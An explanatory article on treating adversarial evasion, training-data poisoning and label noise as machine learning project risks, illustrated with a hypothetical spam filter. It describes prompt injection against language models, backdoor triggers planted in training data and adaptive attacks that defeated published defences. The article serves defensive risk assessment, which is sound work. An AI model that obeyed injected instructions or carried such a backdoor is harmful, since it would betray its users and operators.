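# Adversarial attacks, data poisoning and label noise as machine learning project risks: how they are identified, rated and monitored

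## What the three failures are and what it means to rate a risk

Adversarial attacks, data poisoning and label noise can each make a machine learning system give wrong outputs. In an adversarial attack, someone alters an input so that a trained model misclassifies it. In data poisoning, someone tampers with the model's training data. Label noise is accidental labeling errors in that data. A team building such a system can treat each of these as a project risk by estimating how likely it is and how much harm it would do, then using the estimate to decide how much to spend on protection.

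A hypothetical email filter sorts messages into spam and legitimate mail. It makes one million predictions a month and is right 95% of the time, so it makes about 50,000 mistakes a month even when no one is attacking it. Its operators retrain it every week on 200,000 messages labeled using users' spam reports.

A supervised model like this one is a function f with adjustable numbers, its parameters ω. Training starts from inputs X and their labels Y, and an algorithm adjusts ω until f(X, ω) matches Y as closely as possible. The operators then expect f(Xₜ, ω) ≈ Yₜ for new inputs Xₜ. Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Learning Security in Industry*, mark data that an attacker has altered with an asterisk, which makes it easy to see where each failure enters:

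- Evasion replaces Xₜ with Xₜ* when the model is already in use, so that f(Xₜ*, ω) ≠ Yₜ. The parameters stay as they were.
- Poisoning replaces X with X*, Y with Y*, or both, before training. The result is a different ω.
- Label noise replaces Y with a partly wrong set of labels Ỹ before training, with no attacker involved.

A spammer evades a spam filter by rewording an advertisement until it gets through. A competitor poisons the filter's training data by opening hundreds of accounts and reporting an online shop's receipts as spam. A customer who reports the same receipts because there are too many of them adds label noise.

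### Evasion and prompt injection

An adversarial example, the altered input on which evasion relies, usually has to meet two conditions. If x is the original input and δ the change, then

‖δ‖ ≤ ε and f(x + δ) ≠ f(x).

Here ‖δ‖ is the size of the attacker's change and ε is the largest size allowed. For an image, the size can be the largest change to any one pixel (the ℓ∞ norm), the straight-line distance between the two images (ℓ2) or the number of pixels that differ (ℓ0). The limit ε is meant to keep the correct answer the same. Without it, an attacker could swap a picture of a cat for one of a dog, and the new output would be correct. In a targeted attack, the output must also be a particular wrong label.

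The condition suits images better than email. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), traces early adversarial examples to work on spam filters in 2004. It also points out that text is discrete, so a word cannot be changed by a hundredth, and that the altered text has to keep its meaning. A spammer needs the offer to stay readable and the link to work, and cares little how far the new message is from the old one by some measure of distance. For the email filter, a list of edits that leave the message usable is probably a better limit than ε.

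Prompt injection is a related attack on language models. These models receive the developer's instructions and outside material in one stream of text, and an attacker exploits this by writing instructions into the material. The attacker may be the user, or a third party who plants the text in a web page or email that the model will later process. Like evasion, prompt injection works through the input without changing the trained parameters, and attackers can use some of the same search methods to find effective inputs. But there is often no small change to measure and no single correct label to compare the output with, and the harm may be an action, such as forwarding private mail. The two attacks overlap when a language model is used as a classifier. If the operators replaced their filter with a language model, a spam message containing an instruction to classify it as legitimate would be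 both prompt injection and evasion.

### Kinds of poisoning

Poisoning attacks differ in what the attacker wants the retrained model to do. Some attackers want it to perform worse overall, which Vassilev and colleagues call availability poisoning because it can make the model useless to everyone. In an early case they cite, from 2008, Nelson and colleagues attacked a spam filter by writing spam that contained long runs of words from ordinary mail. After training on these messages, the filter associated ordinary words with spam and blocked more legitimate mail. The attack needed no false labels, because the messages really were spam.

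Targeted poisoning changes the predictions for a few chosen inputs. The competitor in the example wants to block only one shop's receipts. An attacker who controls labels can insert several messages of the chosen kind with the wrong label. If someone else assigns the labels, the attacker has to craft the content of the messages instead, which researchers call clean-label poisoning.

After backdoor poisoning, the model behaves normally until a trigger chosen by the attacker appears in the input. Gu and colleagues introduced the method in 2017 with BadNets. They added a small patch to some training images and changed their labels to a class of their choice, and the trained classifier then put any image with the patch into that class. Against the email filter, the trigger could be an odd phrase in a footer. The attacker would first get messages with the phrase into the training data as legitimate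 mail, and later send phishing messages that contain it. The attacker therefore has to influence both the training data and the inputs at use, and Vassilev and colleagues found no other class of attack on predictive models that requires both.

Availability poisoning usually shows up in ordinary performance figures because it is meant to lower them. A targeted attack or a backdoor may barely change them. If one caused the email filter to make 500 extra mistakes a month, the filter's accuracy would fall from 95% to 94.95%. Few teams would notice the drop, but 500 well-aimed phishing messages could do more harm than the usual 50,000 errors.

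### Kinds of label noise

What matters most about label noise, apart from its quantity, is what the errors depend on. Islam, Kristiadi and Milani (2026), in *Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions*, set out the usual models. Write y for the true label, ỹ for the recorded one and K for the number of classes. Under random noise, also known as symmetric noise, every label has the same chance τ of being wrong, and the errors fall evenly on the other classes:

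P(ỹ = j | y = i) = 1 − τ if j = i, and τ/(K − 1) if j ≠ i.

Under class-dependent noise, the chance of a wrong label varies with the true class. The probabilities form a table T, where P(ỹ = j | y = i) = Tᵢⱼ, and every input in a class shares the same row. Under input-dependent noise (mostly called "instance-dependent" in the literature), the probability P(ỹ | x, y) also varies with the input, so hard or ambiguous cases are mislabelled more often. Islam and colleagues regard this as the most realistic of the three. Some papers use older names for the same models. *Training Gradient Boosted Decision Trees on Tabular Data Containing Label Noise* (2024), for example, uses "noisy completely at random", "noisy at random" and "noisy not at random".

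Suppose that 1% of the email filter's weekly labels are wrong, so 2,000 messages are mislabeled. If the noise is random, these messages are scattered across all the mail. If it is class-dependent, most of them might be spam that users deleted without reporting. If it is input-dependent, they might be mainly newsletters, which some readers want and others consider spam.

*Delving into Instance-Dependent Label Noise in Graph Data* (2025) generated each kind of label noise ten times and counted how often each item received a wrong label. Class-dependent errors fell randomly within each class, while input-dependent errors hit the same items repeatedly, and these tended to be the items on which the model was least certain. A second labeller will therefore catch many random errors but fewer input-dependent ones, because both people are likely to mislabel the same items.

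In the worst case, the labels for some kinds of input carry no information about the true class. Suppose a spam message x is labelled "legitimate" with probability ρ₊(x), and a legitimate message x is labelled "spam" with probability ρ₋(x). The theory in *Model-agnostic information transfer and fusion for classification with label noise* (2026) requires ρ₊(x) + ρ₋(x) < 1 for every x. Under this condition, spam is more likely than legitimate mail to be labelled "spam", so the label is still evidence of the class. If the sum reaches 1, both are equally likely to get that label, and collecting more labels of the same kind will not help.

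An overall error rate can therefore mislead. Islam and colleagues degraded clean images and table entries in controlled ways, had a pool of classifiers label the results, and built 90 test settings from them. Co-Teaching and DivideMix, two popular methods for learning from noisy labels, failed in some of these settings in ways they did not when unreliable raters produced a similar amount of noise.

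### Why intent matters

Lists of machine learning failures tend to separate attacks from accidents, and they can easily omit label noise. *Failure Modes in Machine Learning* (Siva Kumar, O'Brien and colleagues, 2019) lists eleven intentional failures, including altered inputs and poisoning, and six unintended ones, including incomplete testing and a change of environment, but neither list includes wrong labels. Vassilev and colleagues exclude inaccuracy that arises without an attacker. Practitioners often do not separate attacks from accidents. Grosse and colleagues found that the people they surveyed conflated security, which concerns failures that an attacker causes, with safety, which concerns benign ones.

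The distinction matters for rating because attackers adapt. Vassilev and colleagues describe how published defences have looked strong until someone designed an attack specifically for them; Tramèr and colleagues defeated 13 defences this way. Users who report newsletters by mistake do not change tactics when the operators start checking labels, so last month's noise rate is a fair guide to next month's, as long as the users and the mail stay much the same. A measured attack success rate, however, covers only the attacks that somebody tried.

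An attacker also chooses which labels to change. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (2020) reports that Biggio and colleagues flipped training labels for support vector machines, a standard type of classifier, sometimes at random and sometimes by design. The flips chosen by design did damage even when the training method was meant to withstand bad data. *BadLabel* (2023) extends the idea to neural networks, using label errors designed to be hard for algorithms that can handle ordinary noise. So 2,000 wrong labels from an attacker can be a much larger problem than 2,000 from careless users.

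Yet the competitor's fake account and the irritated customer produce the same wrong label, a receipt marked "spam". Examining the whole dataset may not reveal the cause either. Khaddaj and colleagues, as reported by Vassilev and colleagues, showed that nobody can tell a backdoor from a naturally occurring feature of the data without some assumption about the attack. Evidence of intent has to come from elsewhere, such as which accounts sent the reports, when they sent them, and who gains. A team needs to know the cause of its wrong labels to forecast them, though not to count them.

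### Likelihood, impact and the risk register

The best-known general procedure for rating risks is ISO 31000, which the International Organization for Standardization published as *Risk management* (2018). ISO confirmed it in 2023 and now lists it for revision. It is guidance, and organisations cannot be certified against it. It defines risk as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives", which includes good effects as well as bad ones, but only the bad ones matter for the failures here.

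*Risk Identification of Data Science Projects* (Holtkemper, Potanin et al., 2023) summarises the three steps of assessment under the standard. Identification means finding and describing what could happen, and where, when, why and how. Analysis means working out each risk's sources, likelihood and consequences, and the effect of any existing controls. Evaluation means comparing the result with criteria the organisation has set and deciding where it needs to do more.

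Likelihood is the estimated chance that a failure occurs in a stated period or share of predictions. Impact, for which ISO's word is "consequence", is the size of the harm if it does. Many teams combine the two into a risk score so that they can rank their risks. They keep the results in a risk register, a maintained list in which every risk has a rating, an owner, a response and a review date. Before anyone has rated anything, the email filter's register might begin like this:

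| Risk | Likelihood to estimate | Impact to estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Evasion: senders reword spam until it passes | Share of incoming spam that gets through in this way | Harm from the messages that reach inboxes |
| Poisoning: coordinated accounts report legitimate mail | Chance of at least one campaign in a year | Legitimate messages blocked before the operators restore an older model |
| Label noise: users report mail they asked for, or ignore spam | Near certainty; the unknown is the share of the 200,000 weekly labels | Accuracy lost compared with training on correct labels |

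The units differ from row to row. Almost any large dataset contains some label noise, so the team has to estimate how much there is rather than whether it will occur. A poisoning campaign may never happen, but access is little obstacle to an attacker. Siva Kumar and colleagues note that neither altering inputs nor poisoning requires special privileges, and someone attacking the email filter needs only an account.

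### Where the three failures stand in general lists of project risks

A team that starts its risk register from the project-management literature will find little about these three failures. Holtkemper and colleagues searched four databases for papers on the risks or challenges of data science, big data and machine learning projects. They found 354 papers, kept 24 after removing duplicates and screening abstracts and full texts, and added 16 from the references in those 24. They extracted 248 risks from the 40 papers and sorted them into 29 categories. Insufficient project management has 87 risks (35%), data security and privacy has 26, and poor data availability, quality and timeliness has 20.

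None of the 29 categories names adversarial attacks or poisoning, although "cyber attacks" appears as an example under data security and privacy. Wrong labels have no category of their own either and would presumably belong under data quality.

These counts measure how often papers mention a risk, not how often projects suffer from it. Holtkemper and colleagues blur this distinction when they call insufficient project management "the highest risk to occur". They acknowledge that their choice of search terms and their sorting into categories were partly subjective. The search terms matter a good deal, because a paper on poisoning a spam filter is unlikely to contain the phrase "machine learning projects". Eleven categories have only one mention each, so the lower part of the ranking could easily have been different.

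Interviews also suggest that these risks are neglected. *AI Project and Deployment Risk* (2024) interviewed 16 data science practitioners about how they identify and manage the risks of AI projects. Their answers covered six themes: ethical risk, black-box models, data privacy, data storage, financial risks and success criteria. Sixteen people are too few to establish how common a concern is, but neither attacks nor wrong labels were among the themes. A lack of research does not explain the neglect of attacks, since Vassilev and colleagues counted more than 11,000 papers on adversarial machine learning between 2021 and July 2024. Their own taxonomy deliberately leaves open how an organisation should weigh such attacks when it decides what to build.

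## Finding out which of the three a project is exposed to

General lists of project risks rarely mention attacks or wrong labels, so a team has to look for its exposure in its own system. It can begin by drawing the path data takes from source to prediction. It then marks who can change the data at each point, asks who would gain from changing it, and records each exposure in the risk register.

### Drawing the path of the data

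The drawing should start where the data originates, even if that is outside the organisation. It should also include anything that joins the path later, such as user feedback, software libraries and models from other suppliers.

The path for the email filter is a loop. The filter delivers each incoming message to the inbox or the spam folder, and the recipient may report it as spam. Each week the operators collect 200,000 messages, label the reported ones "spam" and the rest "legitimate", and retrain the filter, which then sorts the following week's mail. Anyone who sends an email therefore supplies an input to the current model and possibly a training example for the next one.

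The team should record separately who can write a training example's content and who can write its label, because they may be different people. Vassilev and colleagues give the example of malware classifiers, where attackers can submit files to a threat intelligence platform that security companies use to share suspicious software, but antivirus signatures or another outside process determines the labels. An attacker there can only use clean-label poisoning. Someone with an account on the email service, by contrast, can supply both the message and its label.

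With these marks added, the filter's path looks like this:

| Point on the path | Who can change it | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Incoming message | Anyone who sends email | Evasion; the same message may also enter the training data |
| The filter's verdict | No outsider, but anyone with an account can see it | Spammers test their wording before a campaign |
| Spam reports | Anyone with an account | Poisoning by coordinated accounts; honest mistakes |
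| Messages that nobody reports | The operators, whose rule counts them as legitimate | Label noise from unreported spam |
| Weekly training set | Staff, and anyone who steals their passwords | Poisoning; label noise from faulty processing |
| Software libraries and any pretrained model | Outside suppliers | A backdoor that arrives with the component |

Marking who can write to each point in the drawing shows where an attack could enter, but it can miss label noise. The operators' own rule labels a phishing message "legitimate" whenever its recipients delete it without reporting it, so a label can be wrong without anyone tampering with it. The team therefore needs to go over the drawing a second time and ask how each label is assigned and how it could be wrong even if everyone acted in good faith.

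### Naming the attackers

A vulnerability matters only if someone would exploit it. *Risk Management Framework for Machine Learning Security* (Breier, Baldwin and colleagues, 2020) suggests describing attackers by their motive, goal, skill and equipment. It lists motives such as financial gain, industrial espionage, revenge and fame. The attackers range from amateurs with few resources to state-sponsored groups with almost unlimited ones, with hacktivists and organised crime in between.

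The email filter's most obvious attacker is the spammer, who earns money from messages that get through and can try a new wording with almost no effort. The competitor who wants to block a shop's receipts has more reason to hesitate, because opening and maintaining hundreds of accounts takes work and the benefit lasts only until the operators notice. A phisher who plants a backdoor needs it to survive each weekly retraining, when rewording the message might work as well. If an attacker has an easier way to reach the same goal, the team should note it in the register, since it makes the more elaborate attack less likely.

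Vassilev and colleagues mention several large attempts to poison Gmail's spam filter, so the risk is more than theoretical. Staff also belong on the list of possible attackers, because they can alter the training set directly.

### Writing each exposure as a cause, an event and a consequence

A register entry is more useful if it names a cause, an event and a consequence than if it only says "data poisoning", which doesn't show what to fix or watch. For the competitor, the entry could read: "Because anyone with an account can label training data, coordinated accounts may train the filter to treat a shop's receipts as spam, and customers will stop seeing the receipts." The operators can change the cause, and they estimate the likelihood of the event and the impact of the consequence.

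*The Risks of Machine Learning Systems* (Tan, Taeihagh and Baxter, 2022) makes a similar distinction. First-order risks are ways a system can fail because of its design and data, and second-order risks are the effects of those failures on the world. A team can drop a second-order risk if its system is not exposed to the failure that would cause it. The paper also lists features of a system's setting that raise its risk. Two apply to the email filter, which operates at a large scale and in an open environment, where inputs vary widely.

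Different causes can have the same consequence, as when the competitor and the irritated customers report the same receipts. The team should still keep two entries, because limiting what new accounts can do would hinder the competitor but do little about the customers.

### What the taxonomies and checklists add

A team can mark only the attacks it has heard of. Several published lists can help it find others, though nearly all are about security and are written on the assumption that there is an attacker.

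The NIST taxonomy is most useful for looking up which attacks are possible. Vassilev and colleagues describe six capabilities. An attacker may control the training data, the model, the inputs it receives in use, or its source code, and may be able to query it. The sixth, "label limit", records whether the attacker lacks control over training labels. They link each class of attack to the capabilities it needs, so a team can start from its drawing and find which attacks remain possible. Outsiders can write the email filter's inputs, contribute to its training data and labels, and query it by sending mail to their own accounts, so they can attempt evasion and every kind of data poisoning. Only staff and suppliers can reach the model or the source code.

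The taxonomy also gives each attack an identifier that a team can copy into its register, such as NISTAML.022 for evasion and NISTAML.024 for targeted poisoning. Since June 2025, NIST's web page for the report by Vassilev and colleagues has had a notice of an error on the page where the index begins, so it is worth checking for corrections first. Label noise has no identifier because the taxonomy leaves it out.

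MITRE ATLAS is a public knowledge base from the US research organisation MITRE. It arranges attacks by the steps an attacker takes, from gathering information about the target to causing harm, and illustrates them with case studies. This helps a team see what an attacker does before sending an altered input. In one case that Vassilev and colleagues cite from it, researchers evaded Proofpoint's email protection by first training their own model to imitate it. Every entry in ATLAS involves an adversary, so it does not cover label noise either.

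The Berryville Institute of Machine Learning, a think tank, identified 78 risks across nine components of a typical machine learning system, according to Dark Reading's *Architectural Analysis IDs 78 Specific Risks in Machine-Learning Systems*. The components are raw data, dataset assembly, datasets, learning algorithm, evaluation, inputs, trained model, inference algorithm and outputs. A team can compare this list with its own system diagram to see whether it has left anything out. Evaluation is easy to forget, but a tampered test set could hide the effects of a tampered training set.

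The institute ranked adversarial examples first. Its top ten also included data poisoning and the manipulation of online systems, which keep learning while in use. The email filter learns weekly rather than continuously, but it has much the same weakness. Gary McGraw, one of the institute's founders, told Dark Reading that the analysis was about identifying risks more than what to do about them. One concern in the analysis is whether data sources are trustworthy, which could include careless labellers, but honest labelling errors are not among the risks named in the article.

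The Machine Learning Security Top 10 from OWASP, a non-profit that publishes guidance on software security, is much shorter. Its 2023 edition ranks input manipulation first and data poisoning second. It also includes "model skewing", in which an attacker feeds false feedback to a system that learns from it, and this describes the competitor's spam reports well. The list is useful for introducing colleagues to the subject quickly, but its ten entries, all of them attacks, are too coarse to serve as the basis of a register.

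Breier and colleagues offer questions for each stage of a project. For data collection, they ask whether the sources are trustworthy, whether anyone checked the datasets' integrity, and whether only authorised staff had access. For training, they ask about the data's provenance and whether the environment was isolated. For deployment, the questions include how the model gets its inputs, whether anything validates them, and whether there are audit logs. Some of the answers for the email filter would be worrying, since much of its data comes from strangers.

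One of these questions, whether authorised personnel did the labelling, is related to label noise, but the answer doesn't show whether the labels are correct. An authorised employee can mislabel a newsletter, and an integrity check will still pass if nobody has changed the label since.

None of these five aids seems to treat honest labelling errors as a separate risk, so a team has to add its own questions about them. It could ask what instructions the labellers had, which items two careful people would label differently, what label an item gets if nobody looks at it, and whether a label that was right last year is still right.

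### Whether the attackers in research papers exist in practice

The lists describe what an attacker could do with a given kind of access, but not how many real systems allow it. Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues ran an anonymous survey of 271 practitioners for *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (2023, presented at the USENIX Security Symposium in 2024). They asked whether outsiders could reach the training data, submit inputs, see outputs or obtain the model, and compared the answers with the access that published attacks assume.

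Few participants gave outsiders access to training data. It was closed in 71.6% of cases and public in 6.6%. Only 4.7% of participants opened both the training data and the model's inputs, as a backdoor requires. More were exposed to evasion, since outsiders could query the model in 39.5% of cases. The conditions for white-box evasion, where the attacker also has the model, were met in 4.1% of cases, and those for black-box evasion in 34.6%. All these percentages are of the full sample, including people who skipped questions, so they would be somewhat higher among those who answered.

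The poisoning figures are harder to interpret than the evasion figures, because a company that publishes a dataset does not necessarily let anyone alter its own copy. A company can also restrict access to its dataset but fill it with material from websites that strangers can edit. Among participants whose training data was closed, about 42% took at least some of it from public sources, and 10% took more than three quarters of it from them. The 42% make up around 30% of the whole sample, so training data appears to be exposed through public sources considerably more often than through direct access. Grosse and colleagues did not find out what checks companies run on public data, so it is unclear how much of it an attacker could use.

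Attackers can also reach a project indirectly, through third-party models. Nearly half of the participants (48.1%) fine-tuned such models, meaning they trained them further on their own data. An attacker who has already tampered with one of these models does not need access to the company's data.

The survey also suggests that researchers assume attackers control too much of the training data. In 13 of 16 poisoning papers from an earlier review, the attacker altered between 10% and 30% of the training set. When survey participants estimated how much of their data came from public sources, that range was the least common answer. To alter that share of the email filter's data, an attacker would have to control 20,000 to 60,000 of the weekly messages. Five hundred accounts that each file four false reports a week would supply 2,000, or 1%.

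But an attacker's share of the whole training set can understate the risk from a narrow attack. The competitor cares only about one shop's receipts, and 2,000 false reports might easily outnumber the honest labels for those receipts. For targeted poisoning, the team should ask what share of the relevant messages an attacker could label.

There is a similar mismatch in the number of queries. In most of the black-box evasion papers that Grosse and colleagues compared, the attack needed between 100 and 1,000 queries, but only 4.8% of participants set a limit in that range. About 16% allowed fewer than 100, and a similar share allowed any number. The 4.8% figure understates how many participants allow enough queries for these attacks, because an attack that needs 500 also works under a higher limit, and about 24% allowed at least 1,000. A spammer with a few accounts can send the email filter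 as many test messages as it will accept.

Grosse and colleagues found no significant correlation between participants' knowledge of AI security and how much access they gave outsiders. They suggest that the business model or the application may explain access better. If so, a team cannot assume that whoever opened its system to the public considered the risk of attack.

The sample is limited because Grosse and colleagues recruited through social media, professional chat groups and personal contacts, and about three quarters of the participants' companies had their headquarters in Europe or North America. Participants could report only the routes they knew about, so the real exposure may be greater. The figures measure opportunities for attack, not how often attacks happen.

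The email filter is unusual because outsiders can send it inputs, see its outputs and contribute to its training data, while the model itself stays private. Only 2.6% of the participants, or about seven people, described that combination of access, so the low average for poisoning is not a good reason for the filter's operators to worry less about it.

### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act requires some of this work, but only for systems it classes as high-risk. These include systems for uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring and law enforcement, and certain safety components of products, such as medical devices, that are covered by the EU laws listed in Annex I.

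Article 10 requires training, validation and testing datasets to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, to the best extent possible, free of errors and complete for the system's intended purpose. It also requires providers to manage how they prepare data, explicitly including labelling. A wrong label is an error in a dataset, so Article 10 covers label noise, which the security lists do not. It sets no maximum error rate, so providers must decide how many wrong labels are acceptable and justify that decision.

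Article 15, on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, names data poisoning and adversarial examples and requires measures against them "where appropriate". Grosse and colleagues consider this qualification crucial because access differs so much between systems that not every threat applies to every system. A diagram showing who can write to which data is probably the best evidence a provider can offer for leaving a measure out.

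Neither article applies yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act and entered into force on 27 July 2026. The requirements will now apply from 2 December 2027 to high-risk systems under Annex III and from 2 August 2028 to those under Annex I. The original dates were 2 August 2026 and 2 August 2027, according to *Proposal to amend the AI Act (Digital Omnibus on AI)*, a briefing by the law firm Cuatrecasas. A system already on the market when its date arrives comes under the rules only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Providers and deployers of high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

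The amendment changed little of what the two articles require. It moved the rules on using sensitive personal data to detect bias from Article 10 to a new Article 4a and left the data quality criteria unchanged. It also made explicit a link to the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's law on the security of digital products. A high-risk system that falls under that law and meets its conditions counts as complying with the cybersecurity requirements of Article 15. A team that takes this route should make sure that its declaration of conformity covers poisoning and adversarial examples.

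A spam filter is almost certainly not a high-risk system, so the operators in the example have no duties under either article. They could still use Article 10 as a reminder to check their labels.

### The state of the standards

Both articles are general, and harmonised European standards are meant to provide the technical detail. When a provider follows a standard that the EU has published in its Official Journal, the authorities presume that the provider meets the corresponding requirements. These standards are behind schedule, which the EU gave as one reason for the 2026 amendment. The EU also instructed the Commission to request further standards that would help companies meet the AI Act and product safety laws together.

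International standards are available in the meantime, though following them does not by itself create that presumption. ISO/IEC 23894, published in 2023, adapts the general risk process of ISO 31000 to AI. The ISO/IEC 5259 series, whose first parts appeared in 2024, covers data quality for machine learning and is more relevant to label noise. Breier and colleagues also point to ISO/IEC 27005, on information security risk, for making the analysis repeatable. They add that the general security frameworks predate concern about adversarial attacks on machine learning, so a team has to supply its own list of those attacks.

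### The email filter's register entries

The operators can now write their first entries. They send the risk from software libraries to the company's security team, which already checks suppliers, and include backdoors under poisoning because the attacker would use the same reports and accounts. Some of the 50,000 mistakes the filter makes each month may already come from wrong labels or from spammers who have found a wording that works, but the operators cannot yet tell how many.

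| | Evasion | Poisoning | Label noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cause | Anyone can send mail and, with an account, see where it lands | Anyone with an account can label training data, and the filter retrains on it every week | Users disagree about what spam is, and unreported mail counts as legitimate |
| Event | Spammers reword messages until the filter lets them through | Coordinated accounts submit false labels until the filter blocks a chosen sender or passes messages with a trigger | Wrong labels enter the weekly 200,000, and the retrained filter learns from them |
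| Consequence | Spam and phishing reach inboxes | Customers miss receipts, or phishing gets through, until the operators restore an older model | The filter blocks newsletters that people want and delivers spam that they do not |
| Owner | Filter engineers | Account abuse team | Data team |
| Rating | Not yet scored | Not yet scored | Not yet scored |

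## Measuring how easily altered inputs fool a model

The email filter's operators have written down how evasion would happen, but not how often an altered message would get through. They can estimate this by attacking a copy of the filter and counting the successes. The count depends on which attacks they try, so they need to describe the test precisely and try at least as hard as a real spammer would.

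### Setting the terms of the test

A tester has to specify the attacker's goal, the attacker's access to the model, the changes allowed to the input and the number of queries allowed. The goal may be any wrong output or one particular wrong output. These goals are the same for a spam filter with two outputs, because the only wrong output for spam is "legitimate", which is what the spammer wants.

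How easily an attacker can fool a model depends heavily on their access to it. An attacker who has the whole model can calculate its gradient, which shows how a small change to each part of the input would affect the model's error. Someone who sees only scores, such as "83% likely to be spam", can try changes and keep those that lower the score. A spammer with an account on the email service sees only the final label.

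The operators could let the attacker reword sentences and add ordinary text, as long as the message stays usable. They could also allow 100 test versions of each message.

Repeated tries can fool a model even when the input is unaltered. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) examines an image classifier with a random component that got unaltered images wrong 5% to 10% of the time. An attacker could resubmit the same image until the model made a mistake. If each try has a 5% chance of success and the tries are independent, the chance that at least one of 20 succeeds is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. A tester should therefore state whether a success rate is per try or per input.

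### Attack success rate and robust accuracy

Suppose the filter is as accurate on spam as on other mail, and the operators test it on 1,000 spam messages. It catches 950 of them. The operators then rework those 950 within the agreed limits, and the filter still catches 570. They can report two figures:

- Robust accuracy is 570/1,000, or 57%.
- The attack success rate is (950 − 570)/950 = 380/950, or 40%.

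Robust accuracy describes how well the filter does under attack, so its denominator is all 1,000 messages, including the 50 that the filter misses anyway. The attack success rate describes how often the attacker's work pays off. The spammer has no work to do on those 50 messages, so they don't belong in the denominator. Counting them as successes would raise the rate to 43% and make the attack look better than it is. If A is the accuracy before the attack and S the attack success rate, then

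robust accuracy = A × (1 − S) = 0.95 × 0.60 = 0.57.

Either figure can mislead on its own. If a poor filter caught 600 messages before the attack and 570 afterwards, the attack success rate would be only 5%, but the filter would stop no more altered spam than the first one. Some papers also report the fall in accuracy, which is 38 percentage points for the first filter.

With a sample of 950 messages, the 40% has a margin of error of about three percentage points either way. This margin does not account for attacks the operators never tried.

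A team that tries several attacks should count the filter as fooled on a message if any one of them works. Suppose rewording fooled the filter on 300 messages, adding ordinary text fooled it on 250, and both worked on 170. Together, the two attacks fooled it on 380 messages. Testing rewording alone would have overstated robust accuracy, at 65%. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) recommends counting this way for each input, because a real attacker can pick whichever attack suits it.

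### Why a weak test understates the risk

Measured robust accuracy is an upper limit on a model's true robust accuracy, because a better attack can lower it. This problem is worst for models with a defence, so testing them requires an adaptive attack. The tester designs this attack after the defence is finished, using everything they know about it.

Researchers have been slow to test defences properly against adaptive attacks, which are designed for the particular defence being tested. According to *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026), Carlini and Wagner's early adaptive attacks got past ten proposed methods for detecting adversarial examples. Later work found that seven of nine defences accepted at a leading 2018 conference relied on making the gradient useless to an attacker, and circumvented them. By 2020 nearly all new defences had some kind of adaptive test, including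 almost all of the thirteen that Tramèr and colleagues defeated, but many of those tests reused an attack designed for an earlier defence.

One of the thirteen, k-Winners Take All, keeps only the largest values in each layer of a neural network and sets the rest to zero. Small changes to the input then make the outputs jump, and the gradient at one point gives almost no information about nearby points, so the usual search misses many adversarial examples that still exist. The original paper reported 50.0% robust accuracy for its best version. Tramèr and colleagues smoothed out the jumps by averaging the gradient over 20,000 random changes to the image at each step, and robust accuracy fell to 0.16%.

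Another defence added random noise to each image and raised an alarm if the model's scores shifted too much. Its designers reported that it detected 71.4% of attacks. Tramèr and colleagues then made adversarial images whose scores resembled those of an ordinary image from another class. The detector caught none of them, though it did raise false alarms on ordinary images.

Language models have the same problem. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) describes adaptive attacks that bypassed twelve recent defences. The attacks had success rates above 90% against most of the defences, although most were originally reported to keep attack success rates near zero.

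A team can spot some weak tests without designing a new attack. If a test allows every pixel to change by half the full brightness range, an attacker can turn any image the same flat grey, so no classifier should do better than guessing. Tramèr and colleagues noticed that the reported results for one defence were better than that, which meant the attacks were failing for some reason other than the model's robustness. A test is also suspect if an attack that uses only the model's output scores beats one that uses its gradient, or if running an attack for longer keeps lowering the robust accuracy.

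### AutoAttack and RobustBench

Few teams can afford an expert to design an attack for each model. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduced AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks on image classifiers with all the settings fixed in advance. Two are versions of projected gradient descent, which repeatedly moves the image a small step in the direction that most increases the model's error and brings it back within ε of the original if it has gone too far. The third looks for the smallest change that causes a mistake. The fourth, Square Attack, uses only the model's scores and makes up to 5,000 queries per image.

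Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 models from recent papers on defences. Robust accuracy was lower than the papers had reported for all but one model, where the difference was 0.03 points. The gap was more than 10 points for 13 models and more than 30 for eight. In the most extreme case, the reported robust accuracy was 64.25%, but it was zero under AutoAttack.

A version of k-Winners Take All, one of the 49, shows why the set needs different kinds of attack. Its reported robust accuracy was 52.4%. One of the four attacks failed on every image the model had classified correctly, but Square Attack alone lowered robust accuracy to 20.44%, and all four together lowered it to 18.50%. Further attacks have since lowered it to 7.40%, according to RobustBench, a public leaderboard that ranks models by their results under AutoAttack.

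The main RobustBench table uses CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, and lets an attacker change each pixel by up to 8/255, about 3% of the brightness range. There is a similar table for CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes. These were the leading results in April 2026, with attack success rates calculated from the two accuracies:

| Dataset and model | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy | Attack success rate |
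|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, no defence | 94.78% | 0.0% | 100% |
| CIFAR-10, leading model | 93.68% | 73.71% | 21% |
| CIFAR-100, leading model | 75.22% | 42.66% | 43% |

The newest entries in the CIFAR-10 table, including the leader, date from 2024. The leader's designers used adversarial training, in which a model learns from adversarial examples made during training, and added 300 million synthetic images. A well-known adversarially trained model from 2018 has a robust accuracy of 44.04%, so robustness has improved a lot since then. But tiny changes still make the best model misclassify about a fifth of the images it would otherwise get right.

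AutoAttack is also a fixed set of attacks, so designers can tune a defence to it, deliberately or not. The second model in the table scored 75.28% under AutoAttack, which would have put it first, but fell to 73.10% under attacks adapted to its design. *RobustBench*, the paper that introduced the leaderboard, invites outside researchers to submit such attacks for this reason.

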